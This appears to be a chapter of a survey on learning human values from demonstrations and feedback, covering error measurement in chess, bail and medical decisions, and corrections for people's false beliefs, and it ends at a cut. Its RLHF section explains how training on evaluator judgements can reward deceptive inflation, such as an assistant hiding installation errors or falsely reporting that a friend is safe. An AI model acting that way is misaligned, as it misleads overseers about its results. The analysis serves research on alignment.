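Demonstrations for value learning usually come from people who are good at the task, such as expert drivers, but most of the laboratory studies tested students and online volunteers on gambles they had never seen before. Practice might remove some of the errors those studies found and add others. Researchers have investigated this by comparing the decisions of chess players, judges and doctors with a benchmark for what they should have done. Every such benchmark assumes that the person had a particular goal, which is easy to accept for a chess player and much harder for a judge.

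### Chess, where a mistake can be proved

A chess player wants to win or, failing that, to draw. For positions with six or fewer pieces on the board, computers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the result of perfect play in a tablebase. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used a tablebase to check about 200 million amateur games from an internet server and about 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or loss, or a drawn position into a loss. After they dropped positions that were already lost, where no blunder is possible, they had 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

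The blunder rate rose smoothly with the share of legal moves that were blunders. If a position has *n* legal moves and *b* of them are blunders, a simple formula fits the data well:

$$P(\text{blunder}) = \frac{b}{b + c\,(n-b)}$$

Here *c* is how many times more likely the player is to choose a particular sound move than a particular blunder. The best fit was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. When five of ten legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. When nine of the ten are blunders, the rates are 38% and 8%.

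This is the Boltzmann-rational model for a player who sees only two values, one for moves that keep the result and a lower one for moves that spoil it. The rationality parameter times the gap between those values equals the natural logarithm of *c*, which is about 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the top players. Anderson and colleagues note that their formula departs from the standard version because it treats turning a win into a draw the same as turning a win into a loss. So the usual noise model is a fair first description of skilled people at a real task, at least on average over many positions.

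But most of the variation came from the position, not the player. A rise of 0.2 in the share of blunders among the legal moves increased the amateurs' error rate more than a drop of 600 rating points did, although a player with a 600-point advantage almost always wins. Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict blunders on a set of amateur decisions, half of which were blunders. It was right 75% of the time when given the difficulty of the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings and 53% when given only the time left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve its accuracy. Ratings were more useful when the exact position was held constant, raising accuracy to 62%. A learner that gives each demonstrator a single rationality parameter therefore misses the larger source of variation, which is how easy each decision is to get wrong.

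The amateur games allowed three minutes a side, and the blunder rate hardly changed until a player had about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, presumably because they did not know what to do. If that holds in other tasks, a learner should give less weight to choices the demonstrator hesitated over.

Some positions do not fit the noise model. In several that came up thousands of times, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones, while a rationality parameter that rises with skill predicts the opposite. The player to move had a forced win and could not lose whatever happened, so there was no hidden strategic reason to give the win away. One plausible explanation is that stronger players have learned a rule of thumb that works in most endings but fails in these, though Anderson and colleagues do not establish the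 cause.

Tablebases cover only the end of the game. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a human of a given strength will play, whereas an ordinary chess program looks for the best move. The paper also describes networks trained to predict whether a player will blunder in a given position. It defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's probability of winning by at least 10 percentage points, so mistakes can be labeled at any stage of a game.

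This benchmark is less reliable. Anderson and colleagues had decided against using the evaluations of chess programs because a program may prefer one of two moves that lead to the same result, and the labels would then mix the human's mistakes with the program's quirks. But a tablebase treats two drawing moves as equal even if one sets the opponent a problem that most people fail to solve. That move is better against a fallible opponent, and a measure based on the probability of winning can take this into account. So even in chess there is a little doubt about what counts as a mistake. *Maia-2* (2024), the successor to Maia, uses a single model to predict the moves of players of different strengths. Because the goal of the game is known, the difference between the moves such a model predicts and the best moves is a direct estimate of human error.

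### Bail decisions and the outcomes nobody sees

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The natural way to assess that decision is by whether the defendant would return to court if released. Researchers can observe this only for defendants the judge releases, so nobody learns whether jail was necessary for the others.

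In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues compared these decisions by New York City judges with an algorithm's predictions of each defendant's risk. *Man and machine* (2026) explains how they dealt with the missing outcomes. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could use the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they simulated a range of possible outcomes. They estimated that releasing people by predicted risk could cut crime (including failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

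*An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) studied Virginia, where judges receive a recommendation from a risk-scoring tool. It treated the judge's decision and the tool's recommendation as imperfect predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend or miss the trial if released, and estimated the error rates of both. By its estimate, 17.9% of defendants would have done so. Where the tool recommended detention, judges correctly detained 84.9% of the defendants who would have reoffended or missed the trial. Where it recommended release, they correctly released only 54.7% of those who would have done neither. These rates depend on a statistical model, since no record shows what the detained defendants would have done. The judges' decisions are also not independent of the tool's recommendations. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), which applies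 the same kind of model to data from Prince William County for 2016 to 2019, notes that judges generally consider the recommendation before they decide.

A rate of 54.7% means that judges jailed nearly half of the harmless defendants whom the tool would have released. Poor prediction could produce this rate, but so could the belief that releasing a dangerous person is far worse than jailing a harmless one. A judge who believed this would jail many harmless defendants on purpose, and would also catch most of the dangerous ones. We can't tell from the rate how much is due to mistakes in prediction and how much to the judges' view of which mistake matters more.

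### What if the judge has other aims?

The objection applies to every study that scores professionals against an outcome. A judge may care about the defendant's job or children, the seriousness of the charge, or press coverage. Even the official aim requires judges to balance the burden of bail on the defendant against the risk that the defendant will not return, as *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) describes. Researchers do not fully agree on the official aim in New York. *Man and machine* describes the law as limiting judges to the risk of flight or rearrest, whereas Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives only the risk of failure to appear.

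The judge may also know things the record leaves out. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined judges' written justifications in Harris County, Texas, for cases that looked alike in the data but ended differently. It traced the differences to errors in the forms, crimes in other counties that the database did not contain, and details that came out at the hearing. One judge granted release on a personal bond partly because the defendant had been in custody elsewhere, which the court data did not show. A learner using that database would have attributed the decision to inconsistency.

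Rambachan shows how serious the difficulty is. If every recorded trait of a defendant may affect the judge's aims, almost any pattern of decisions is consistent with perfect prediction. The same is true if there is no limit on what the jailed defendants might have done. To find mistakes, a researcher has to restrict both. Rambachan's method does so in five steps:

1. Describe the judge's aims by the costs of two outcomes: jailing someone who would have come back to court, and releasing someone who does not. A judge who minimises the expected cost releases everyone whose risk is below some threshold. If the first outcome costs 0.3 and the second 0.7, the threshold is a 30% risk. The researcher does not need to know the figure.
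2. List the traits that may change the threshold. If the list contains race and age, the judge may be as prejudiced or as lenient as they like on those grounds. Every other recorded trait, such as earlier missed court dates, may matter only as evidence of risk.
3. Compare defendants who are alike on the listed traits and so face the same threshold. Any group the judge released should have a failure rate at or below it, and any group the judge jailed should have a rate at or above it. This remains true if the judge learned something in the courtroom, because the threshold applies to the risk after the judge has taken that into account.
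4. Use other judges to limit what the jailed defendants could have done. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of a certain group, and a fifth of those released fail to appear. That is 18% of the group. Even if all of the remaining 10% would have failed, the rate for the whole group cannot exceed 28%. A strict judge who gets the same mix of people releases 60% of them, and 15% of those released fail, which is 9% of the group. At most another 19% of the group can be would-be failures in the strict judge's jail. Since that judge jailed 40% of the group, the failure rate among them is at most 19/40, or 47.5%.
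5. Look for a misranking. If the strict judge also released a group of the same race and age in which 55% failed to appear, no threshold can explain both decisions. The judge let out people at 55% risk and locked up people at 47.5% or less.

Rambachan applied this test to the 25 busiest judges in New York City, who heard 243,118 of the cases in the sample between 2008 and 2013. The records divide defendants into 134,062 combinations of traits, with about four cases in each, which is too few to compare. He therefore grouped defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model trained on the releases of other judges. He also repeated the test with different lists of traits that may affect the judges' aims:

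| Traits that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The corrected figures are safer, because some judges would fail by chance when 25 are tested. The lowest, 20%, is five judges, and the version Rambachan published in 2024 also reports "at least 20%". This is the minimum share of judges who make mistakes, not the share of decisions that are wrong. Judges who pass the test may still make mistakes that it cannot detect.

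All of the largest misrankings involved defendants in the two highest or the two lowest bands of risk, perhaps partly because a misranking is easiest to detect when the groups are far apart. Where the data allowed an estimate, the judges behaved as if the riskiest and the safest defendants were more alike than they were. Rambachan calls these systematic prediction mistakes, but a judge who predicted perfectly and then decided partly at random would fail the same test, because that judge would also release a few very risky people and jail a few very safe ones. The test can show that something is wrong with a judge's decisions, but not whether the cause is bias or random error.

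The test also depends on the list of traits. None of the four lists includes the defendant's sex, yet women made up 19.7% of the defendants these judges released and 10.6% of those they jailed. A judge who accepted a higher risk before jailing a woman, perhaps because she was more likely to have children to look after, could fail the test without mispredicting anything. Rambachan acknowledges this, describing a failure as evidence against the joint claim that the judge predicts accurately and the list is right. A researcher can defend a list by pointing to established practice, by showing that the results survive when it changes, or by arguing that the law forbids the other traits to matter. The last defence treats an improper aim as a mistake, which may suit a court but is less suitable for a system learning what the judge wants.

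Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed the test with an algorithm. When the algorithm decided only the cases of defendants at the extremes of risk, the results were at least as good as the judges' own, however he weighed unnecessary jail against missed court dates. When it made all of their decisions, the worst-case result was up to 25% worse under some weightings. For defendants in the middle of the range, these judges may well have had useful information that was missing from the record. A value learner could likewise rely on their decisions where the evidence of error is weak and discount them at the extremes.

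In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation and overrule it. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, so that being more lenient or stricter did not count as being less accurate. When overruling the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. Differences in aims could still affect this comparison, because a judge may prefer to release particular kinds of people.

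### Doctors who test the wrong patients

The same reasoning works in an emergency department, where doctors have to decide whether to test a patient for a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and looked for cases where the doctor's decision did not match the prediction. A mismatch alone proves little, because only the doctor has seen the patient. So Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the patients' later outcomes to judge whether the doctor or the algorithm had been right.

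Doctors tested many patients who were predictably low-risk and gained nothing from the test, but failed to test others who were predictably high-risk. A doctor who earns money from tests or fears a lawsuit will test too many people, and one under pressure to save money will test too few, but both should still test the riskiest patients first. Testing low-risk patients while passing over high-risk ones means ranking patients in the wrong order. To check the result, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences in testing rates between shifts, which gave similar patients different chances of a test depending on when they arrived.

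Mullainathan and Obermeyer also offer some evidence, which they describe as suggestive, about the form of the doctors' error. The bail studies mostly lack such evidence. The doctors seemed to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to symptoms that people associate with heart attacks, especially chest pain. A planner could include this bias by increasing the weight on the most typical symptoms and dropping many of the others.

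The assumption about aims is more plausible here than in court, since doctor and patient both want to find a heart attack if there is one. It can still fail, for example when a doctor decides not to test a very frail patient because the treatment that would follow is too dangerous. A comparison based on risk alone would count that decision as a mistake. Rambachan notes that studies of medical testing generally assume that the doctor's costs and benefits are the same for every patient. Researchers who make that assumption need to exclude patients for whom it is clearly false, or show that their result does not depend on them.

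### When professionals disagree

When a decision has no outcome to check, researchers can still measure how much professionals disagree by giving several of them the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe such an audit of an insurance company in their book *Noise* (2021). Underwriters independently set premiums for the same cases. The company's executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, as when one underwriter asks for $7,250 and another for $12,750.

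The underwriters all worked for one company and were supposed to apply the same standards, so when two of them set different premiums for the same case, at least one was wrong. Nobody needed to know the correct premium to see this, which makes an audit an easy way to measure the spread between people, one of the things a learner needs to know about an error. But an audit cannot detect errors that everyone shares. If every underwriter charged 20% too much, it would produce the same figure for the spread.

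Disagreement between judges is harder to interpret. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently. Some of that is surely inconsistency, but judges also hold different values about how severe the law should be, so two judges can disagree without either making a mistake. Courts also rarely give two judges the same case, so researchers have to compare cases that look similar on paper, which can be misleading, as the Harris County files show.

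*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes another explanation for unpredictable decisions, based partly on half a million asylum rulings by 441 judges. If irrelevant factors strongly influence a judge's rulings, the judge may have only weak preferences about the relevant ones. In an audit, the same judge would count as noisy. The Boltzmann-rational model cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a careless judge with strong preferences would produce the same rulings as a careful judge with weak ones.

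### Do measured errors carry over to other tasks?

To infer someone's goals from their behaviour, a learner has to know their errors, but every study here had to assume the goals in order to measure the errors. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring errors in chess, or any other task where the goal is not in dispute, and applying those measurements to tasks where the learner has to infer the goal. Shah and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea. The approach assumes that errors stay the same from one task to the next, and there is little evidence on whether they do.

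Within a single task, people's errors can have the same form but differ in size. The same formula described amateur and top chess players, with *c* changing from 15 to 100. Individuals within a profession also differ a good deal. A minority of Angelova's judges did at least as well as the algorithm when they overruled it, so a correction based on the average judge would make their decisions look worse than they were. The laboratory comparison of money and food found only a moderate correlation between a person's present bias in the two tasks, which have far more in common than chess and medicine do.

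The errors found in different professions do not match closely either. Rambachan's judges responded too little to differences in recorded risk, while Mullainathan and Obermeyer's doctors responded too much to chest pain. Both could result from relying on a few familiar signs and neglecting the rest, but the resemblance is loose, and a learner could not use it to work out how far to adjust a particular decision. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether the difficulty of a decision matters more than skill in medicine and driving, as it does in chess.

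Differences in feedback are a reason to expect that findings about human error from the tasks that are easiest to study will transfer poorly to other decisions. A chess player who throws away a win usually finds out within minutes and can learn from it, while a judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The choices we would most like a system to learn values from, such as which career to follow or how to care for an ageing parent, are more like the judge's. People make them rarely, and no one measures how good they were.

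None of these studies followed the same people from one kind of task to another. A direct test would measure each person's errors in several tasks with known goals, fit a model to all but one, and check how well it predicted the errors in the task left out. If the model failed, there would be little reason to trust it on a task with an unknown goal. Even if it succeeded, the learner would still have to assume that people err in the same way on tasks where their errors can't be checked against a score.

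## Acting on false or missing information

A judge who jails a harmless defendant because the file contains someone else's convictions may have reasoned correctly from false information. A value learner has to distinguish such mistakes from bias, because a well-reasoned choice based on false information is still evidence of what the person wants, provided the learner accounts for what the person believed at the time.

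### Inferring wants and beliefs together

Suppose the person does not know the true state of the world and has a belief *b*, which gives each possible state *s* a probability *b(s)*. In a single choice, the value the person expects from action *a* is an average over those states:

$$Q_R(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q_R(s, a)$$

The person maximises this quantity, or comes close to it with Boltzmann noise, even if the result in the real world is poor. The learner sees neither *R* nor *b*, so it has to infer both from the action:

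$$P(R, b \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b, R)\,P(b)\,P(R)$$

This version assumes that what people know is independent of what they want. The learner then adds up the probabilities over all possible beliefs to estimate the reward function alone.

Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels from home to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will look for another motive, such as wanting a walk. Invented numbers can illustrate how much the learner's conclusion depends on this assumption. Before observing the trip, the learner thinks the person is equally likely to want coffee or a walk. Someone who wants a walk goes past the café with probability 0.3. Someone who wants coffee goes there with probability 0.9 if they think it is open and 0.05 if they know it is closed.

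A learner that assumes full knowledge uses the 0.05:

$$P(\text{coffee}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.14$$

Now suppose the learner allows a 70% chance that the person did not know about the closure. The probability that a coffee drinker makes the trip becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645, and

$$P(\text{coffee}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.645}{0.5 \times 0.645 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.68$$

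The trip also raises the learner's estimate of the probability that the person thought the café was open, from 70% to 89%, because the trip is easier to explain if the person didn't know it was closed. Coffee remains the likelier motive as long as the initial probability is above 29%.

More observations can widen the gap between the two learners' estimates. If the same person later walks to a different café that is also closed, the learner that assumes full knowledge lowers its estimate for coffee to 3%, while the other, again allowing a 70% chance of ignorance, raises its estimate to 82%. But if the person returns to the first café at the same hour the next day, having already found the door locked, ignorance no longer explains the trip. The second learner should then cut its estimate from 68% to 26%, which requires it to track what the person has had a chance to find out.

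*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for a whole series of actions, following earlier work by Baker and colleagues. The observer starts with a prior probability for each combination of goal, starting state and first belief, and for every action multiplies it by three factors:

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{belief, goal}) \times P(\text{new state} \mid \text{old state, action}) \times P(\text{new belief} \mid \text{new state})$$

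The first factor is how the person acts on a belief, the second is how the world responds, and the third is how the person's belief follows from the new state. The observer then sums the results over every possible state of the world, since the observer may not know the true state either. The paper simplifies the problem by assuming the person knows the environment perfectly, which leaves only the goal and the state to infer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had earlier built an algorithm for people who may be ignorant as well as inconsistent over time.

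Sometimes an action has more than two possible explanations. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's cases, someone takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. They may believe it works and want to be cured, they may have picked up the wrong pill and want the effect of a different drug, or they may want the side effects. A learner could tell these apart by giving the person information. Someone who believed in the drug would probably stop on learning that it doesn't work, and someone who had picked up the wrong pill would switch to the right one, but someone who wanted the side effects would carry on.

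Forgetting is harder to model. In their third case, a person keeps forgetting and resetting their passwords, and a learner that watches the keyboard might infer that resetting passwords is the goal. A partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of a person with limited information, does not easily explain this behaviour. It lets people start out ignorant and learn from what they see, but people also forget things they once knew, and they forget some strings of characters and not others. So the learner needs to model the person's memory as well as what they have seen.

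### A wrong picture of how a machine responds

The café customer is wrong about the state of the world. People can also be wrong about the transition function, which describes what their actions do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) assumed that when a person controls a machine badly, their actions may be almost perfect for a machine that responds the way they imagine.

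The method has three steps:

1. Record the person doing several tasks with known reward functions, such as steering to a series of marked targets.
2. Find the imagined transition function that makes those actions most probable. For each task *i*, the value of an action has to satisfy

$$Q_i(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T_{\text{imagined}}}\left[R_i(s, a, s') + \gamma V_i(s')\right]$$

where *s′* is the state the person expects to reach, *V_i(s′)* is the value of carrying on from there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The rewards are known and the same imagined function has to fit every task.

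3. Keep that function fixed and use it in place of the real one when inferring the person's reward function in a new task.

One training task is not enough, because the learner could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people only imagine results that some action could really produce, which helped when the person misunderstood the effects of actions in the same way everywhere.

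Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference on simulated users in a small gridworld. The users had their controls mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary IRL, which assumed that the users understood the controls, failed to learn their rewards, while IRL that used the recovered beliefs about the controls learned them accurately. A method that estimated the rewards and these beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the three-step method. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the users' beliefs too hard to identify.

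Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Their play best fit a game that ran more slowly than the real one. To assist them, a program worked out where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the command whose effect in the real game came closest to that result. With assistance, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with assistance and 2.75 without.

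This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence about what the players believed. A player who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if it ran at a lower speed. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may similarly know how a system works but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too much to compute. Telling players the true speed would help if they had a false belief about it, but would do little if they reacted slowly. The experiment with people also did not test reward inference, since everyone was trying to land.

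### Demonstrators who are still learning

A person can correct their beliefs through experience while the learner is watching, which violates Ramachandran and Amir's assumption of a fixed policy. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) asked what happens when the demonstrator starts ignorant and improves with practice. A music service user, for example, may not know how much they enjoy a genre until they try it.

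In the simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana. Suppose the buttons are instead so unreliable that each gives either fruit half the time. A demonstrator who knows this has no reason to favour one button, so an observer can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. A beginner who presses the first button and gets an apple will tend to press it again if they like apples, and try the other one if they prefer bananas. The beginner wrongly concludes from one chance result that the first button is more likely to give apples, but this mistake reveals which fruit they prefer.

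This advantage also appeared in some larger simulations. In a five-by-five gridworld, learning demonstrators were more informative than fixed ones when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less informative when choices were reliable (β = 10).

The learner has to know whether the demonstrator is fixed or improving. The gridworld had 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, a learner that treated an improving demonstrator as fixed had barely raised the probability of the true reward function above 4%, and so had a learner that treated a fixed demonstrator as improving. A roughly correct assumption about the demonstrator worked much better. Giles and Chan varied a number, between 0 and 1, that controls how the demonstrator learns from later rewards. When its true value was 0.5, a learner that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true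 reward function a probability of at least 20%.

The first few demonstrations did the most damage when the learner wrongly assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour was fixed. Letting people practise before recording them therefore helps, and Giles and Chan note that experimenters commonly do this. But people can't practise a decision such as choosing a career. Giles and Chan's demonstrators were all programs following one of a few simple learning rules, and they leave open whether these rules describe how people learn.

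### Misinformation that looks like caution

*Health Insurance for "Humans"* (Handel and Kolstad, 2013) is a rare study that links people's stated beliefs to their real choices. Employees at a firm with a staff of more than 50,000 chose between a comprehensive health insurance plan and a cheaper one that left them paying more of their own medical bills. Both plans gave access to the same doctors and treatments.

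Many employees chose the comprehensive plan even though they could have expected to save a substantial amount with the other plan at little extra risk. An economist who saw only these choices would usually conclude that the employees strongly disliked risk. But in a survey sent to 4,500 employees, about 20% wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% were not sure. On average, those with the false belief would pay $2,267 more for the comprehensive plan than correctly informed employees would.

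Handel and Kolstad express the estimated dislike of risk using a gamble with an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing some other amount. A person indifferent to risk would take the gamble if the possible loss was anything below $1,000.

| What the model allows for | Largest loss the average employee would accept |
|---|---|
| Dislike of risk only | $367 |
| Also the tendency to stay with last year's plan | $812 |
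| Also misinformation and the expected hassle of using each plan | $913 |

The employees were much less cautious than their choices suggested. Most of the correction comes from inertia, which Handel and Kolstad estimated by comparing new employees with existing ones. The survey answers account for the last $101, which reflects hassle as well as false beliefs. But they report that the final estimate of $913 hardly changes when they model inertia differently, which makes it more trustworthy than the division between causes.

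The remaining difference still matters for policy. The firm later withdrew the comprehensive plan, and Handel and Kolstad estimated how much the extra risk from such a change would cost employees. Their full model gave $62 a person. Without the survey answers, the estimate was $148 with inertia and $511 without it. These calculations assume that a false belief about access to doctors stops mattering once a person is in the cheaper plan, which is reasonable because both plans offer the same doctors. The assumption is less clearly reasonable for hassle, because employees may be wrong to expect it or may really face it.

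These figures come from the working paper; the version published in 2015 also reports that the survey measures are important predictors of choice. A learner cannot reuse the size of the correction elsewhere. Handel and Kolstad point out that in another market, allowing for misinformation could raise the estimated dislike of risk instead of lowering it, depending on which plan people are wrong about. The employees took the survey soon after choosing a plan, so some may have known more about their own plan because they already used it. The researchers tested for this and did not think it explained their results.

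### Judging results that cannot be seen

In all these cases the learner watches a person act. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person instead judges the result of a system's actions, so the person's false beliefs may be about what the system has done. In the hidden-friend case that Soares describes, for example, the operator sees a report that the friend is safe and some money has been saved, but does not see the friend.

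Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into a formal model. An evaluator compares two sequences of events but sees only observations *o* and *o′*. From each observation the evaluator forms a belief *B* about what happened, and the choice follows the usual curve in the expected values:

$$P(o \text{ over } o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o]\; -\; \mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o']\right)}}$$

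Here *G* is the return, the total reward of a sequence. Standard training ignores *B* and treats the judgements as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, this training favours whatever policy looks best to the evaluator.

Suppose the operator values the friend's safety at +10, the friend's abandonment at −100 and the money saved at +2. If the operator trusts the report completely, the honest outcome looks worth 10 and the betrayal looks worth 12, though the betrayal is actually worth −98. At β = 1 the operator prefers the betrayal 88% of the time, and a system trained on those judgements learns to abandon friends and report that they are safe. If the unexplained savings made the operator suspect even a 2% chance that the report was false, the betrayal would look worth only 9.8, and the operator would prefer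 the honest outcome.

Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong. *Deceptive inflation* makes results look better than they are. Their example is a software assistant that hides the error messages from a failed installation, so the user thinks nothing went wrong. *Overjustification* makes the actual results worse in order to remove the evaluator's doubts, as when a system that has taken the friend to safety then spends the operator's money on hourly proof. Lang and colleagues prove, again for fixed observations, that a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these. Neither requires an intention to deceive, because training directly rewards looking good.

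An obvious remedy is to include the evaluator's belief in the learner's model. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers the return up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. In other cases, no amount of feedback removes the remaining ambiguity, which can be large enough for the learned policy to be arbitrarily bad. In the hidden friend example, an operator who always believes the report gives abandonment no weight in any comparison, so the operator's judgements would be the same whether they valued it at −100 or +100. To learn this value, even a learner with an exact model of the operator's belief would need comparisons in which the operator could see a friend being abandoned.

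At the opposite extreme, an evaluator who knew exactly what policy the system was following and reasoned perfectly about its consequences would make judgements that were right on average, even without observing anything. This case is unrealistic, but it shows that the problem comes from what the evaluator believes about the system as well as from the missing observations.

### What evaluators believe about the system

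An evaluator who sees everything in a clip may still have to guess what the system would do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly but terrible if it drives poorly. An evaluator who prefers the cliff road may be assuming that the car will drive perfectly after training. One who prefers the inland road may simply doubt the car's driving, but a learner that ignores beliefs could infer that the evaluator likes slow journeys.

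In their model, the evaluator scores each action by how much it improves the outcome if the system afterwards behaves as the evaluator expects. The ideal expectation is whichever one leads to the best trained policy. If the evaluator's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, then

$$\text{return after training} \ge \text{best achievable return} - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error of 1 can therefore cause a loss of up to 10. The proof assumes noiseless judgements, single-step clips and a policy that stores a separate action for every state. A large neural network does not fit the last assumption, because changing its behaviour in one state can change it in others.

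The researchers tested the idea in a gridworld with a cliff. The system moved at random some of the time, and simulated evaluators held different beliefs about how often. The table gives the average return after training:

| Evaluator's belief about random moves | None in reality | 10% in reality | 30% in reality | 50% in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
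| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the system that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when evaluators thought it was perfect. For the system with 30% random moves, an accurate belief beat a belief in perfection by only 0.37. A smaller error was not always less harmful either. For the system with 50% random moves, evaluators who expected 10% did more damage than those who expected none. The simulations therefore support correcting large misjudgements of a system, but do not show that every improvement in accuracy helps.

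Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants to test whether real people's beliefs affect their judgements. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of the car driving legally, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis included only answers that participants were extremely confident about, from the 138 people who remained after attention checks and some random removals to make the groups equal in size.

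This shows that a short video can shift people's judgements, but the study did not train a car on those judgements, so whether better-informed ones produce a better driver remains untested. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators a representative sample of what the system can currently do. A developer could also manipulate evaluators by showing them only the system's successes.

### What each correction must know in advance

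All of these corrections replace the assumption of perfect information with other knowledge, which has to come from outside the behaviour or judgements being interpreted.

| Correction | What it must know in advance |
|---|---|
| Joint inference, as in the café case | How likely each false belief is, what the person has had a chance to learn, and how people act on each belief |
| Reddy and colleagues: recover the person's picture of a machine | The person's goals in several training tasks, how the machine really responds, and a simple form for the person's mistake |
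| Giles and Chan: model the demonstrator's learning | The type of learning rule, the demonstrator's starting beliefs, and everything they have experienced since |
| Handel and Kolstad: measure beliefs by survey | Which facts affect the choice, and what each person thinks about them |
| Lang and colleagues: model what evaluators cannot see | What the evaluator believes after each possible observation |
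| Dandekar and colleagues: correct evaluators' expectations | What the system will be able to do after training |

Some of this information is much easier to get than the rest. Researchers can ask people in a survey whether two insurance plans cover the same doctors, and they can set laboratory tasks with known goals. But nobody can list what an evaluator would believe after every possible observation of a complex system. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that finding the ideal expectation may take knowledge no one has, so they use that expectation only as a theoretical standard. In practice, they advise showing people the system's current behaviour, which requires much less knowledge.

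The learner's own information can also be wrong. Suppose the café has extended its hours, but the learner's records are out of date. If someone walks there, a learner that allows for ignorance will still correctly infer that they want coffee, but it will wrongly conclude that they are mistaken about the hours. If it then steers them elsewhere, they will miss out on the coffee. It would do better to tell them that its records list the café as closed and let them decide whether to go.

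## When a departure from rational choice is a mistake

The café customer would agree, after finding the door locked, that the trip was a mistake. Few people defend acting on a false belief once they have the facts. Other departures from rational choice are harder to classify. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 may know the odds and turn it down again tomorrow. An experiment can show that this person does not maximise expected money, but to call the refusal a mistake we also need a standard for what the person should have done.

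Economists and psychologists have proposed several standards for deciding when a departure from rational choice is a mistake, and these standards classify some ordinary cases differently. A value learner has to adopt one, at least implicitly, because it attributes whatever it treats as a mistake to the planner and everything else to the reward function.

### Three departures

The researcher Owain Evans, interviewed by Davey (2018) for *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, described a person who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party with a friend. The choice could reflect a bias towards immediate pleasure, or the person may value living for the moment. Evans thinks that telling the two apart is difficult, and in general perhaps impossible.

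The refused gamble, which loss aversion can explain, is a second case.

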